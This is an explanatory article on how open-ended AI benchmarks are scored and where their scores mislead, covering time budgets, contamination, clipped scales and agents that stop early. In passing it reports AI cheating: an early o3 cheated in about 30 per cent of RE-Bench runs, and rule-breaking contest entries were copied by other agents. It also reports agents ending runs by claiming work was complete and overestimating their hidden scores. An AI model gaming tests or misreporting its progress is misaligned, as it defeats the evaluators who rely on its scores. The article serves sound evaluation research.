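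Organisers can list a disqualified answer separately, which lets them publish an interesting result without displacing one that obeyed the rules. An entry that breaks some of the Hutter Prize's rules may qualify for a related benchmark that offers no prize. Parameter Golf had a separate track for models that took longer than ten minutes to train, although the size limit still applied.

Organizers also need to act quickly when submissions break the rules. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that some rule-breaking submissions got unusually strong scores, and other participants' AI agents then copied and built on them. Because hundreds of submissions arrived on some days, OpenAI built an AI tool to flag suspicious ones for human review.

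Voiding an answer may not be enough to deter cheating if solvers can escape detection. Suppose reviewers catch 99 per cent of cheating and give it 0, while an honest solver gets 10,000 digits. Cheating still has a higher expected score if it produces more than a million digits, and when scores have no limit, a large enough cheat may always be worthwhile. Taking the median of five attempts helps a great deal, because a solver who cheats every time then needs to escape detection at least three times, which has a probability of about one in 100,000 if each check is independent. The checks won't be independent if they all miss the same trick, so a designer should also void all five attempts when reviewers catch deliberate cheating in one.

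## What have tests of this kind found about AI systems?

Most open-ended tests of AI systems have a best possible answer that nobody knows, as with the kissing number in five dimensions. A fastest program exists because every program takes some time to run, and a tightest packing exists because shapes can't fill more than the whole box. Unlimited tasks like the prime search are rare among published AI tests. If a score stops rising in a prime search, a solver with more time could always do better, but on a packing problem the solver may already have the best answer without anyone being able to tell.

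### People and agents under the same clock

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, became a model for later tests. It has seven tasks in machine-learning research engineering, each with a finite but unknown best result. The agent starts from a working solution that scores 0. A reference solution scores 1, and better solutions score above 1. METR also had human experts attempt the tasks under the same time limits so it could compare them with agents.

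Whether the agents or the experts did better depended on how much time they had. With two hours for each task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents improved on the starting solution quickly but gained less than the experts did from extra time.

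Those agents used 2024 models, so the comparison is a poor guide to current systems. High scores from later models also need checking, since an early version of o3 cheated in about 30 per cent of its RE-Bench runs. Newer tests mostly keep the two reference points but differ in which result gets the top score.

### Against experts and published code

*FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collects 156 problems from programming contests and computer-science research. These too have finite but unknown best answers. An answer that fails to beat a trivial baseline scores 0, and one that matches a human expert's solution, or a proven bound on some problems, scores the maximum of 100.

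In one problem, a program has to work out a hidden ordering of 1,000 numbers. It proposes a sequence, learns how many positions are right, and tries again. A simple method needs about 10,000 proposals and the expert's method about 6,000. A program that needs 8,000, halfway between the two, scores 50, and one that needs only 5,000 scores 100, the same as the expert. There must be a minimum number of proposals, because the number can't fall below zero, but the designers don't know what it is.

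In December 2025, no model came close to the human experts. On the contest problems, Gemini 3.0 Pro had the best model score, 29.4, while human experts scored 95.4. Claude Opus 4.5 led on the research problems, also with 29.4. The models had to write each program in one go, without the chance to run it that most programmers would expect.

On a problem about packing shapes into a rectangle, GPT-5 wrote invalid programs in about 30 per cent of attempts, often because it stored the shapes as a list of moves. When the researchers added one sentence telling it to keep the rectangle as a two-dimensional grid, invalid programs fell to about 10 per cent of attempts, and nearly 80 per cent of attempts scored between 80 and 85.

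Ten months later, in *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave agents much better working conditions and a different reference. They took software that researchers had released with a paper, deleted the code that implemented the paper's contribution, and had an agent write a replacement. The agent has five hours and can submit versions for a practice score at any time. It passes only if its final version beats the original code on every measure and every hidden test case. The 48 tasks involve quantities such as speed and memory use, and for most of them the best possible result is again finite but unknown.

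The original code is public, so a model may have seen it in training, but recalling it would not be enough to pass at least some of the tasks. In one video-generation task, for example, the replacement can take at most 0.96 times as long as the original, so an exact copy would fail.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks, or 58 per cent. Each of the other eleven agents passed fewer than half, and 16 tasks were not passed by any agent. Current systems can therefore often beat published research code, although each agent tried each task only once. The difference between 29 and 58 doesn't measure progress, because 29 is an average score for single answers and 58 is a pass rate for agents with tools and five hours.

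Every pass counts the same, so the score doesn't show how far an agent exceeded the pass mark. One task is to let someone look up a database entry without revealing to the server which entry they read. Most agents passed. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced a large part of each reply with two checksums, an idea from disk storage, and made the lookups far smaller than any other passing agent did. Mang and colleagues noticed this only by reading the code. GPT-6.1 Sol got a slightly higher final score with a much smaller saving.

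### Against a field of contestants

A test can also score answers without a fixed reference solution. *ALE-Bench* (2025) uses past AtCoder Heuristic Contests, in which people write programs for routing, scheduling and similar problems. Each problem has finitely many possible answers, so a best one exists, but it isn't known. According to Epoch AI's *ALE-Bench*, the test covers 40 contests and converts each result into a rating from 0 to roughly 3,500, based on where it would have ranked among the human contestants.

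The Japanese company Sakana AI, which created the test with AtCoder, also entered its agent in live contests. In May 2025 the agent came 21st among more than 1,000 people, the company reports in *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. Sakana AI says the agent later won a contest with 804 human participants, using $1,300 of computing.

The AtCoder World Tour Finals have one division for open-ended problems and another for problems with exact solutions. In 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI model in the open-ended division. In 2026, an OpenAI model beat every human contestant, according to the title of The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* describes both years'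 finals.

*FrontierCS 2* says that agents stay below the top human experts on ALE-Bench and in AtCoder's heuristic contests, which is hard to accept given these wins. The remark could still be true of other systems, since a company can enter a specialised agent in a contest while benchmark results cover ordinary models. A win in one contest is also weaker evidence than a high average over 40 contests.

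Once a system's scores would place it first in all 40 contests, writing better programs can't improve its rank. Its raw scores could still improve until they reached the optimum, which is unknown.

### Against reported results, with clipped scores

*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents choose hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training a model, such as the size of each learning step. In each of 30 machine-learning experiments, the agent sees the result of a baseline run and can then change the settings five times, using the full results of earlier runs. The best settings exist but are unknown. The baseline scores 0 and the original researchers' reported result scores 1. Scores below −1 count as −1, and scores above 1 count as 1.

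Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.407, followed by GPT-5.5 with 0.305. Choosing settings at random scored −0.034, and the best of three conventional methods scored 0.018. No agent reached the reference on average. Because of the cap, we can't tell from the averages whether an agent went past the reference on some tasks. Both leading models are now several versions old.

The reference was also hard to match, because each run in the main comparison used only about 10 per cent of the original experiment's training budget. Even agents that chose the right settings might have fallen short of the reported result. When Huai and colleagues allowed full training, the average scores rose.

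The lower limit on scores also affected the ranking. GLM-4.7 averaged −1, the lowest possible score, on the two graph-learning tasks, which put it behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro overall, with 0.112 against 0.175. On the other 28 tasks, GLM-4.7 led with 0.19 against 0.18. The limit prevents one disastrous result from outweighing everything else, as it otherwise could, but it also makes bad and disastrous results indistinguishable.

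### Against an estimate of what is possible

A designer who expects systems to pass the best human result can set the top of the scale higher. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) did this for 26 engineering tasks, including speeding up database software and designing an electric aircraft. Agents have 4 to 18 hours for each task. The starting solution scores 0 and a "ceiling" scores 100 per cent, with scores capped at both ends.

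Six of the ceilings are the best possible scores, such as solving every chess puzzle. The others are estimates of what current technology could achieve. For example, the ceiling for a task about concrete buildings is a cost 0.37 per cent below that of the best known design. Agents may be unable to reach some of these estimates and may exceed others, so a score of 50 per cent doesn't mean that an agent is half as good as an engineer.

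| Model | Average of eight attempts | Best of eight | Share of time used | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 54.6% | 68.3% | 86% | $105 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44.2% | 58.3% | 95% | $235 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.6% | 58.4% | 75% | $76 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.2% | 57.1% | 95% | $52 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 32.8% | 51.0% | 92% | $196 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12.4% | 23.4% | 56% | $1.37 |

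The low scores are partly deliberate, because Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which a leading agent averaged two-thirds of the way to the ceiling. They kept only 26 of about 400 candidates. On the aircraft task, only one of 112 attempts, a design by Claude Fable 5.2, reached the ceiling.

The agents were scored on hidden cases that they never saw. On the tasks where the researchers could compare practice and hidden scores, agents scored about 18 points higher on the practice cases. Gemini 4 Argon's gap was 35 points, and ranking the models by practice scores alone would have moved it from eighth place to fifth. When asked to predict their hidden scores, the models overestimated by 21 points on average. An agent that sees only the practice cases can keep improving its score on them without improving what the designer cares about.

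### Against the record

In 2025, Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics and reported that it matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. Only some of the problems have a finite limit on their answers, but a program can score the answers to all of them.

A match is hard to interpret because the record may be the best possible answer, or AlphaEvolve and the earlier searchers may all have stopped at the same weaker one. A new record may also leave plenty of room for improvement. AlphaEvolve added one sphere to the kissing record in eleven dimensions, and other agents then added 11 more. A count of broken records treats both improvements equally.

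Nobody knows whether elliptic curves have a largest possible rank. Some of these curves have infinitely many rational points, which are points whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. The rank is, roughly, the number of independent points needed to generate the others. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's November article *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*.

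The words "at least" are there because finding 32 independent points on a curve shows that its rank is 32 or more, but the curve might have others that nobody has found. If ranks have no limit, this is an unbounded-answer task like the prime search; otherwise it is more like the kissing problem. The scoring is the same either way, since a new curve can only be compared with earlier ones.

### Counting until the count fails

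A designer can measure how hard a question gets before the solver fails, instead of measuring the answer. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave models a row of identical letters separated by commas and asked how many there were. A row can be any length, so the score has no limit in principle, although the researchers stopped at 3,000 letters.

The test started with one letter and tried every length in order, once each. The score, called the counting capacity, is the length that best separates shorter lengths, where more than half of the answers are exactly right, from longer ones, where fewer than half are. The first mistake isn't used as the cut-off because in 284 of the 296 measurements the model gave a correct answer at some greater length after its first mistake.

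Every model with a measurable limit stopped counting accurately well before 3,000. Across 205 models, some measured both with and without step-by-step reasoning, the median capacity was 50 and the highest was 627. Accuracy usually collapsed over a short range of lengths. Many wrong answers were round numbers or were off by exactly 100.

Guessing scores almost nothing because a near miss counts as wrong. A model that always answers "50" is right at only one length. If a model can estimate the rough size and has a one in four chance of guessing correctly at each length, the probability that it gets more than half of the first 49 lengths right is below one in 1,000. For the first 97 lengths, it is below one in a million.

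If the lengths are tried in order, a solver that remembered the previous question could just add one to its last answer. The models can't do this because they receive each row in a separate prompt. In an earlier version, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan drew the lengths at random, which would also stop a solver that kept notes. They also had to forbid tools, because a one-line program can count the letters.

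The result also depends on the symbols used. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the letters but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. Repeated measurements of one model can differ by 20 to 30 per cent, so small differences between models mean little. Still, the models ranked in much the same order when Dai and Fan changed the symbols, and the largest capacities were dozens of times the smallest.

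Across 77 models tested with reasoning switched on and off, reasoning used a median of 224 times as much output, but the median change in capacity was zero. Some models gained and others lost. Dai and Fan suggest that written notes help little here because the letters are identical, so a model can't match a note such as "40 so far" to a particular letter.

### What more time and more attempts buy

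Extra time usually raises scores on tasks where an agent can try something, see the result and improve it. In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's research group Seed measured this on 134 long tasks, including scientific problems, software projects, mathematical proofs and games. Some tasks have a definite end, such as a complete proof, while for others the best possible result is unknown. Five models worked on each task for 12 hours at a time, and the researchers recorded each agent's best score so far.

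Averaged over all the tasks, the score after *t* hours closely followed an S-shaped curve:

*M*/(1 + (*h*/*t*)^β).

Here *M* is the level that the curve approaches, *h* is the time it takes to reach half of *M*, and β sets how steep the curve is. If β is 1, an agent with *h* = 2 reaches half of *M* after two hours, 75 per cent after six and 90 per cent after 18. Going from 75 to 90 per cent takes 12 hours, twice as long as reaching 75 per cent.

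The formula fits so well partly because a best-so-far score can never fall, and because averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the long plateaus and sudden jumps in individual runs. Other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for this formula. A line that rises by the same amount with each doubling of time had an error of 0.72. The evidence that scores flatten is therefore much stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. The formula did have some predictive value, since the first 6.5 hours of data were enough to forecast the rest of the 12 hours to within about a point.

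Some of the flattening may come from the scale. *EdgeBench* scores run from 0 to 100, so no curve can rise steadily forever. In the prime search, each doubling of the time makes the longest prime about 26 per cent longer, with no upper limit. That score would also level off if a designer capped it at a reference length.

An older test found a similar pattern as the number of steps increased. In *OPT-BENCH*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 machine-learning tasks and ten hard combinatorial problems. All have finite best answers, though most are unknown. The starting solution scores 0 and an expert's scores 1. On the machine-learning tasks, GPT-4o averaged 0.53 after 5 steps, 0.58 after 10 and 0.61 after 20. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose more, from 0.30 to 0.48. No model reached the expert's level on average, but the models date from 2024 and 2025.

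More work can also make the final answer worse. In AgentHPOBench, only the last of the five settings counts, and some agents found a good setting and then abandoned it. Counting the best run instead would measure whether an agent can find good settings, but not whether it can recognise them.

Repeated attempts also raise scores, provided someone can pick out the best one. In *FrontierCS*, Gemini 3.0 Pro's score on the contest problems rose from 29.4 for one attempt to 52.1 for the best of five. More thinking within a single attempt was a less reliable way to raise scores. GPT-5 scored 15.3 at the medium reasoning setting but only 12.6 at the high one.

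In OWE-Bench, the best of eight attempts scored 14 to 18 points above the average for the seven strongest models. But an agent can't see its hidden scores, and choosing the attempt with the best practice score recovered only about half of the possible gain. A prime search doesn't have this problem, because the solver can check that each number is prime and count its digits.

One long attempt often beats several shorter ones that take the same total time. Cole and colleagues gave two models either the full time limit or two attempts of half the length, and kept whichever short attempt had the better practice score. The single long attempt won by 5.7 points on average. Keeping the short attempt with the better hidden score instead would have reduced that lead to 3.4 points. EdgeBench also found that continuous work beat independent restarts. The older RE-Bench results don't support a general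 rule, because some agents did best with many 30-minute attempts and others with fewer two-hour ones.

Which model scores highest can also depend on the time limit. Cole and colleagues ran six models with limits as short as 1/128 of the full time, which is less than four minutes on an eight-hour task. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. The two were level at a quarter, and Fable led by 10 points at the full limit. Each doubling of the time added about 5 points to the GPT models' scores. The Claude models gained about 2 points per doubling at the shortest limits, rising to about 10 at the longest.

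Scores on some tasks had nearly stopped rising by the end of a run. On two of them, the concrete buildings and a page-layout task, the second quarter of a full-length run added about 9 points and the last quarter about 2. One more hour in a fresh run added only half a point. The time limit still affected scores on other tasks, so the average combines both kinds of task.

The ranking of models changes again when cost is taken into account. In *FrontierCS 2*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led at the smallest budgets per run and Claude Opus 5.5 led at the largest. In OWE-Bench, GPT-6.1 Sol scored only 3 points below GPT-6 Astra at less than a quarter of the cost.

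A time limit can change a score even when no run reaches it. When Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours for the aircraft task instead of four, its score rose by 14.3 points. Yet most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours, and no run reached its limit. With the shorter limit, Opus often stopped after about an hour. Comparing these scores therefore requires knowing how much time the solvers thought they had, as well as how much they used.

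## Does a higher score show greater ability?

Suppose one solver finds a prime of 9,000 digits in the one-hour task and another finds one of 6,000. You might conclude that the solver with the longer prime is better at finding large primes, but that conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Both answers are admissible.
2. Each solver got its answer by its own work, within the budget.
3. In this task, having more of the ability under test leads to better answers.
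4. The scale reflects how much better one answer is than the other.

Zhu and colleagues describe a benchmark that accepted answers requiring no ability. In τ-bench, agents handle requests from airline customers, and some of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The benchmark counted an empty response to these as a success, so an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of task validity, which requires that a solver can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested.

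A checker can also reject good work. In *The Endless Exam*, Zhang (2026) asked nine models to find the largest or best mathematical object of some kind in each of 69 problems, and scored each answer by its ratio to a reference, with no cap. On one problem, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found a valid code of 19,683 words but scored 0 because it wrote the code's description as lists of integers instead of strings of digits. METR advises designers to make their scoring tolerate minor formatting errors, and this error would probably have qualified.

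### Finding an answer or remembering one

For 30 of Zhang's problems, the reference is a published record. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 0.25 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.76. With web access and the ability to run code, Luna averaged 0.96 and Astra averaged 0.998. Astra matched 29 of the 30 records, Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 matched 23 each, and none of the three models beat a record.

These scores may reflect skill at searching the literature more than skill at mathematics. A solver that copies the records will match them exactly, whereas one working independently would probably fall slightly short of more of them. But the models could also run programs and had a larger budget, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from copying.

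The usual way to prevent copying is to change the problem. For example, *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a benchmark based on a university mathematics competition, changes the variables, constants and wording of many questions with the aim of keeping them equally hard. Several experiments have measured how much scores fall after such changes.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of cause and effect. The researchers trained small models from scratch and controlled how often the test problems appeared in the training data. Seeing the problems raised the models' scores, but the gain disappeared when they changed the wording or the numbers. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, so a current model might learn something more general from the same problems.

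*AlgoBench* (2026) compares models' success rates on original programming problems and altered versions of them. For problems published in 2020, success rates were 38.2 percentage points higher on the originals. For problems from 2024, the gap was 23.1 points. Models have had more opportunity to memorise older problems, so the 15-point difference between these gaps is better evidence of recall than either gap alone. The remaining 23.1 points could come from the altered versions being harder.

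The same caution applies to *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), in which AI agents repeatedly rewrote familiar computer-science problems. The average accuracy of twelve models fell from 86.0 to 56.4 per cent on problems with efficient solutions, and from 61.4 to 41.9 per cent on a group of problems with no known efficient solution. The rewriting removed recognisable textbook phrasing but was also meant to make the problems harder.

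Recall doesn't always change which models rank highest. *FrontierOR* (2026) audited 180 optimisation tasks based on published papers by giving each model only a paper's title and asking it to describe the method. Removing every task for which any model seemed to know details of the paper left 74 tasks. Some models in the middle of the ranking changed places, but the leaders stayed the same. The audit may have missed some cases, because a model could fail to recognise a title and still recall the method.

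METR recommends tasks that have no public solution now and, ideally, never will. It also warns that a task can suddenly become easier when someone publishes a library that solves it with a single call. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) avoided published answers by giving agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. Such questions are safe only until the papers appear, so a designer needs a steady supply of new questions.

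Giving the prime task a random beginning makes each attempt a new problem and takes almost no effort, but a solver can still remember a good method. To test whether a solver can devise its own method, the designer also needs problems to which the known methods don't apply.

### Skill or computing power?

A solver with a faster machine can find a longer prime without being any more skilled. To judge how serious this problem is, one can give a simple program more time and see how much its answer improves. When Zhang increased the time for such programs from 10 seconds to 600, the results improved by less than 10 per cent on every measured problem in eight of the fourteen families. In a prime search, 60 times as much computing makes the prime about 3.7 times as long. The prime task is therefore much more sensitive to computing power than those eight families, at least with the programs Zhang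 tried.

The obvious solution is to give every solver the same budget, but the designer has to decide what to equalise. In OWE-Bench, the 26 engineering tasks that Cole and colleagues gave to agents, the best model depends on that choice. (A token is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes.)

| What the solvers have equal amounts of | Best of the six models compared |
|---|---|
| Time, at the full limit | Claude Fable 5.2 |
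| Tokens, up to the most that Astra used | GPT-6 Astra |
| Money, from about $0.33 to $50 an attempt | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Money, below about $0.33 an attempt | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |

None of these is a neutral unit of work. Fable used an average of 211 million tokens per attempt and Astra used 89 million, but each of Astra's tokens cost more than five times as much. Companies set their own prices and can change them overnight without changing the model. Time depends partly on how many machines the company uses to run the model. The prices in OWE-Bench also leave out hardware, even though one model used 51 hours of processor time in total and another used 714 on the seven tasks that came with a graphics processor.

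A designer can publish a curve of scores against budget instead of a single score. *TML-Bench* (2026) reports results for limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds because producing a quick first solution and improving it over time are different abilities. If one solver's curve is higher everywhere, the choice of budget within that range doesn't affect the ranking. If the curves cross, it does, and someone has to decide which budget matters on grounds other than the scores. There is also no agreed way to compare the budgets of two systems when their tokens, prices and speeds all differ.

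### What a restriction removes

The prime task bans network access and published primes. But METR advises against restrictions that wouldn't apply in the real situations it is concerned about, since a real agent could use the internet and run code. METR wants to measure the "ability to do things in the world and achieve goals", which includes looking things up. If someone just needs a large prime, it makes sense to copy a known one.

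METR also suggests restricting internet access to prevent cheating and giving agents local copies of documentation instead. These recommendations are compatible if the designer bans finished answers but allows ordinary tools. The prime task does this by providing PARI/GP and GMP while keeping the solver offline. The result shows what the solver can do when nobody has already found the answer, which is a narrower conclusion than METR usually wants.

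Other restrictions can penalise the ability under test. Suppose a test of number theory bans every form of prime that has a quick primality proof. A solver who knows Proth's theorem can no longer benefit from it, and scores 0 after overlooking the ban and submitting a 10,000-digit Proth prime. A solver who has never heard of the theorem still gets full credit for a 2,900-digit prime.

Even a simple length limit can make extra thinking lower a model's score. In the part of Zhang's test without tools, each model had 128,000 tokens per problem for its reasoning and answer. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.90 at medium reasoning effort but only 43.73 at high effort, because 32 of its 69 responses reached the limit and scored 0, whatever the model had worked out by then. In the part with tools, models could save an answer as they worked. Claude Opus 5.5 ran out of time on one problem but got full credit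 because it had saved an answer that matched the record. The prime task allows repeated submissions for the same reason.

### Stopping early

A solver can never finish a task with no largest answer, so it has to decide when to stop. An agent that submits a 6,000-digit prime after ten minutes gets the same score as one that used the whole hour and could not find a larger one.

Agents often stop before their time runs out. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 665 runs by seven models on AutoLab, a set of 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66 per cent of the runs, the agent chose to stop, typically after using about a third of its time. On FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks with a 20-hour limit, 77 per cent of runs ended before the deadline.

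The agents tended to stop soon after submitting something, whether or not it had improved their score. In 87 per cent of the AutoLab runs that agents ended themselves, they finished by claiming that the work was complete. They checked the clock in only 10 per cent of all runs.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether agents that stopped before the deadline could have scored higher by continuing. They compared each stopped run with other runs by the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that moment and were still going. By the deadline, these other runs had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. They may have differed from the stopped runs in some way that the comparison missed, but the gains are still good evidence that many agents stopped while they could have improved.

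Stopping early can also change a ranking. In AutoLab, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 typically used 21 per cent of the time allowed. They came sixth and seventh out of seven when Zheng and colleagues divided each model's improvement by the time allowed, but first and second when they divided it by the time the model used. The second calculation favours models that stop early, because progress is usually fastest at the start. When the models were compared over the same early part of the run, however, Gemini still came first and GPT-5.5 came third.

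*AutoLab* (2026), which introduced the tasks, concludes that persistence predicted success better than anything else. In other tests, some agents stopped with much of their time or money unused. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents up to ten hours to improve small language models, and two usually stopped within two or three hours. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had six days and $3,000 to spend on model use. They left more than half the money unspent, even though their instructions encouraged them to use what remained and they could check the balance at any time.

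Other agents run out of budget before they finish. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), the testing software cut off 21 of 60 runs because each had used up its 5 million tokens. Some agents did much better when the researchers removed the limit, while others had stopped early on their own and produced poor work. *BAGEN* (2026) reports that agents usually underestimate how much of their budget the rest of a task will take, and that models better at solving tasks don't necessarily estimate this better.

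Instructions sometimes improve an agent's score. Cole and colleagues got better aircraft designs from Claude Opus 5.5 by telling it that it had more time. But GLM-5.3 worked for the same time and got the same score whether they told it that it had eight hours or sixteen. Telling agents to check each change before submitting it made them more cautious but didn't improve their scores.

Changing the software that runs the agent may be more reliable. *EdgeBench* used software that prevented agents from stopping early. Scores often rose further when the software also kept a written goal visible to the agent or repeatedly restarted it, though not on every task. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), a standard agent answered at most 30.7 per cent of a set of web-research questions, however many extra searches the researchers allowed. A version that tracked its remaining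 budget answered 29.8 per cent with a budget of 3 and 37.4 per cent with a budget of 200.

Whether an early stop makes a score misleading depends on what the designer wants to know. If the designer wants to know whether an agent can work overnight without supervision, it should get a low score for stopping early. METR lists making persistent progress among the skills it wants tasks to test. But the same score is too low if the designer wants to know how dangerous or useful a model could be if someone kept restarting it.

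### What does 0.9 mean?

In one of Zhang's families of problems, the task is to find large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2, no three of which lie on a line (where counting wraps round from 2 to 0). In six dimensions, the largest has 112 points. Pairing every point of one such set with every point of another gives a cap set of 112 × 112 = 12,544 points in twelve dimensions. GPT-6 Astra did this and scored 0.97, because the best known answer has 12,928 points.

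In another family, the task is to build a network with as many points as possible, in which each point has at most three links and you can get from any point to any other in at most ten steps. The record is 1,250 points. Zhang's simple method reaches only 94, which is 0.075 of the record, and Astra averaged 0.30.

| Problem | Simple method | Record | Astra's ratio to the record | Astra's score with the simple method as the baseline |
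|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap set, 12 dimensions | 12,544 | 12,928 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Network, 10 steps | 94 | 1,250 | 0.30 | About 0.24 |

Judged by the ratio, the cap-set result looks much better than the network result, but the simple method gets the same answer on the cap-set problem. On the network problem, even 0.30 is four times what the simple method achieves. A score of 0.9 would mean almost nothing on the cap-set problem but would be a remarkable improvement on the network problem. Setting the score's zero at a simple method's result removes much of this difference, but the score still doesn't measure how hard it is to close the remaining gap to the record.

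Difficulty can also change sharply between neighbouring sizes of the same problem. For networks with at most four links per point, Astra scored 0.53 when the limit was five steps, 0.98 at six and 0.15 at seven. Its networks for five and seven steps had almost the same number of points, 192 and 195, while the record rose from 364 to 1,320. Zhang ran each size only once, so luck may explain part of the pattern. But a designer who chose six steps would have judged the model very differently from one who chose seven.

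A score of 1 doesn't mean that an answer is the best possible. In six dimensions, a cap set that scores 1 can't be improved, because 112 is also the proved maximum. In twelve dimensions, the proved limit is 50,571 points, about four times the record. Zhang therefore reports a second number, called gap closed, for answers that beat the reference. If *a* is the size of the answer, *h* the reference and *b* the proved limit, it is

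ln(*a*/*h*)/ln(*b*/*h*).

With a reference of 100 and a limit of 400, an answer of 200 closes half the gap, because it is one of two possible doublings. The best model averaged only 0.075. Some of the proved limits may be far above anything that exists, so this low average doesn't necessarily mean the models could do much better. For primes there is no limit, so the formula can't be used.

Strong solvers can also get similar scores even when the scores have no cap. With tools, the three models in Zhang's test averaged 0.998, 0.985 and 0.961 on the problems with published records.

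The scores spread out on the full set of 69 problems, mostly because of a few results. Claude Opus 5.5 led Astra by 36.9 points. A single problem, on which Opus scored 27 and Astra scored 9, accounted for 26.1 of those points. Without that problem and ten others about placing points in a square or triangle, Astra would have been slightly ahead. Opus's answer to that single problem was also as large as the required file format allowed, so it had reached a ceiling.

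Small differences in score may also be due to luck. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) tested three models on logic problems with 10 to 100,000 variables and found that repeated runs of the same model differed most on problems at the edge of what it could do. A solver is at that edge whenever it tries to beat its own best answer, so a single attempt is especially weak evidence in this kind of task.

### Which ability?

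Even when all four premises hold, the designer has to name the ability carefully. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) sets out several parts of construct validity, including whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability and whether the results correlate with tests of similar abilities, and only with those. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, in which more than half had a disputed definition of what they were meant to measure, or none at all. Nearly half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it.

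In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test how scores on different benchmarks correlate. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks measure different things, models should rank more similarly on two reasoning benchmarks than on one of each, but often they didn't. In some cases, rankings were more similar across benchmarks with the same answer format than across benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same ability.

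Which ability a high score reflects is a particular concern for open-ended tests. Suppose the same models come top in a prime search and in a sphere-packing task. They may be better at mathematics, but both tests also reward writing fast programs and continuing to work until the time runs out. The designer could check whether the models rank the same way on a timed programming task with no mathematics in it. If they do, "mathematical ability" is probably the wrong name for what the prime search measures.

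A high score for improving a fixed number is not enough to show that an agent can choose a worthwhile question or recognise a dead end. In an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents completed all the engineering for two research projects without help, which is the kind of work that many open-ended benchmarks score. But the original researchers reviewed the resulting papers and firmly rejected both. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, responded to criticism by adding caveats, and rarely abandoned an approach that wasn't working. The experiment covered only two projects, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and newer models have appeared since.

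### What to report

Zheng and colleagues recommend publishing the share of the budget used and the improvement per unit of working time next to each score, and stating whether the software lets an agent stop. They also suggest recording every intermediate score and why each run ended. Cole and colleagues also want the time used reported beside the score. The other details below follow from the objections to each premise.

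| What to state | What readers can't judge without it |
|---|---|
| The raw score of every attempt, and how the designer combined them | How much was luck |
| The baseline, the reference and any proved limit, with dates and budgets | Whether 0.9 is easy or nearly impossible |
| The time allowed, the time used and why each attempt ended | Whether the solver reached its limit or gave up |
| The hardware, tools, tokens and cost | Whether a higher score came from more computing |
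| Which problems and answers were public, and any checks for copying | Whether the solver found the answer or remembered it |
| Each restriction and the reason for it | Which skills the test excludes |
| How many answers the reviewers voided, and why | How far to trust the remaining scores |

For the prime task, an entry with invented results might look like this:

> **Solver X, finding a long prime with a given beginning.** The five attempts gave primes of 5,200, 5,700, 6,000, 6,300 and 6,900 digits, with a median of 6,000. The median scores 0.50 on a scale where 0 is the 2,000 digits a short library script reaches and 1 is the 10,000 digits of the best result under these rules up to 1 June 2026. The score has no upper limit. Each attempt used a new random string, one processor core and no network. The solver was told that it had 60 minutes and ended each attempt itself after about 25. Model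 use cost $4 per attempt. The solver used Proth's theorem, which the rules allow. Reviewers found no rule-breaking.

This entry shows that the solver left 35 minutes unused. If it had used the same program and planned for the full hour, it would probably have found a prime of about 8,000 digits and scored 0.75.
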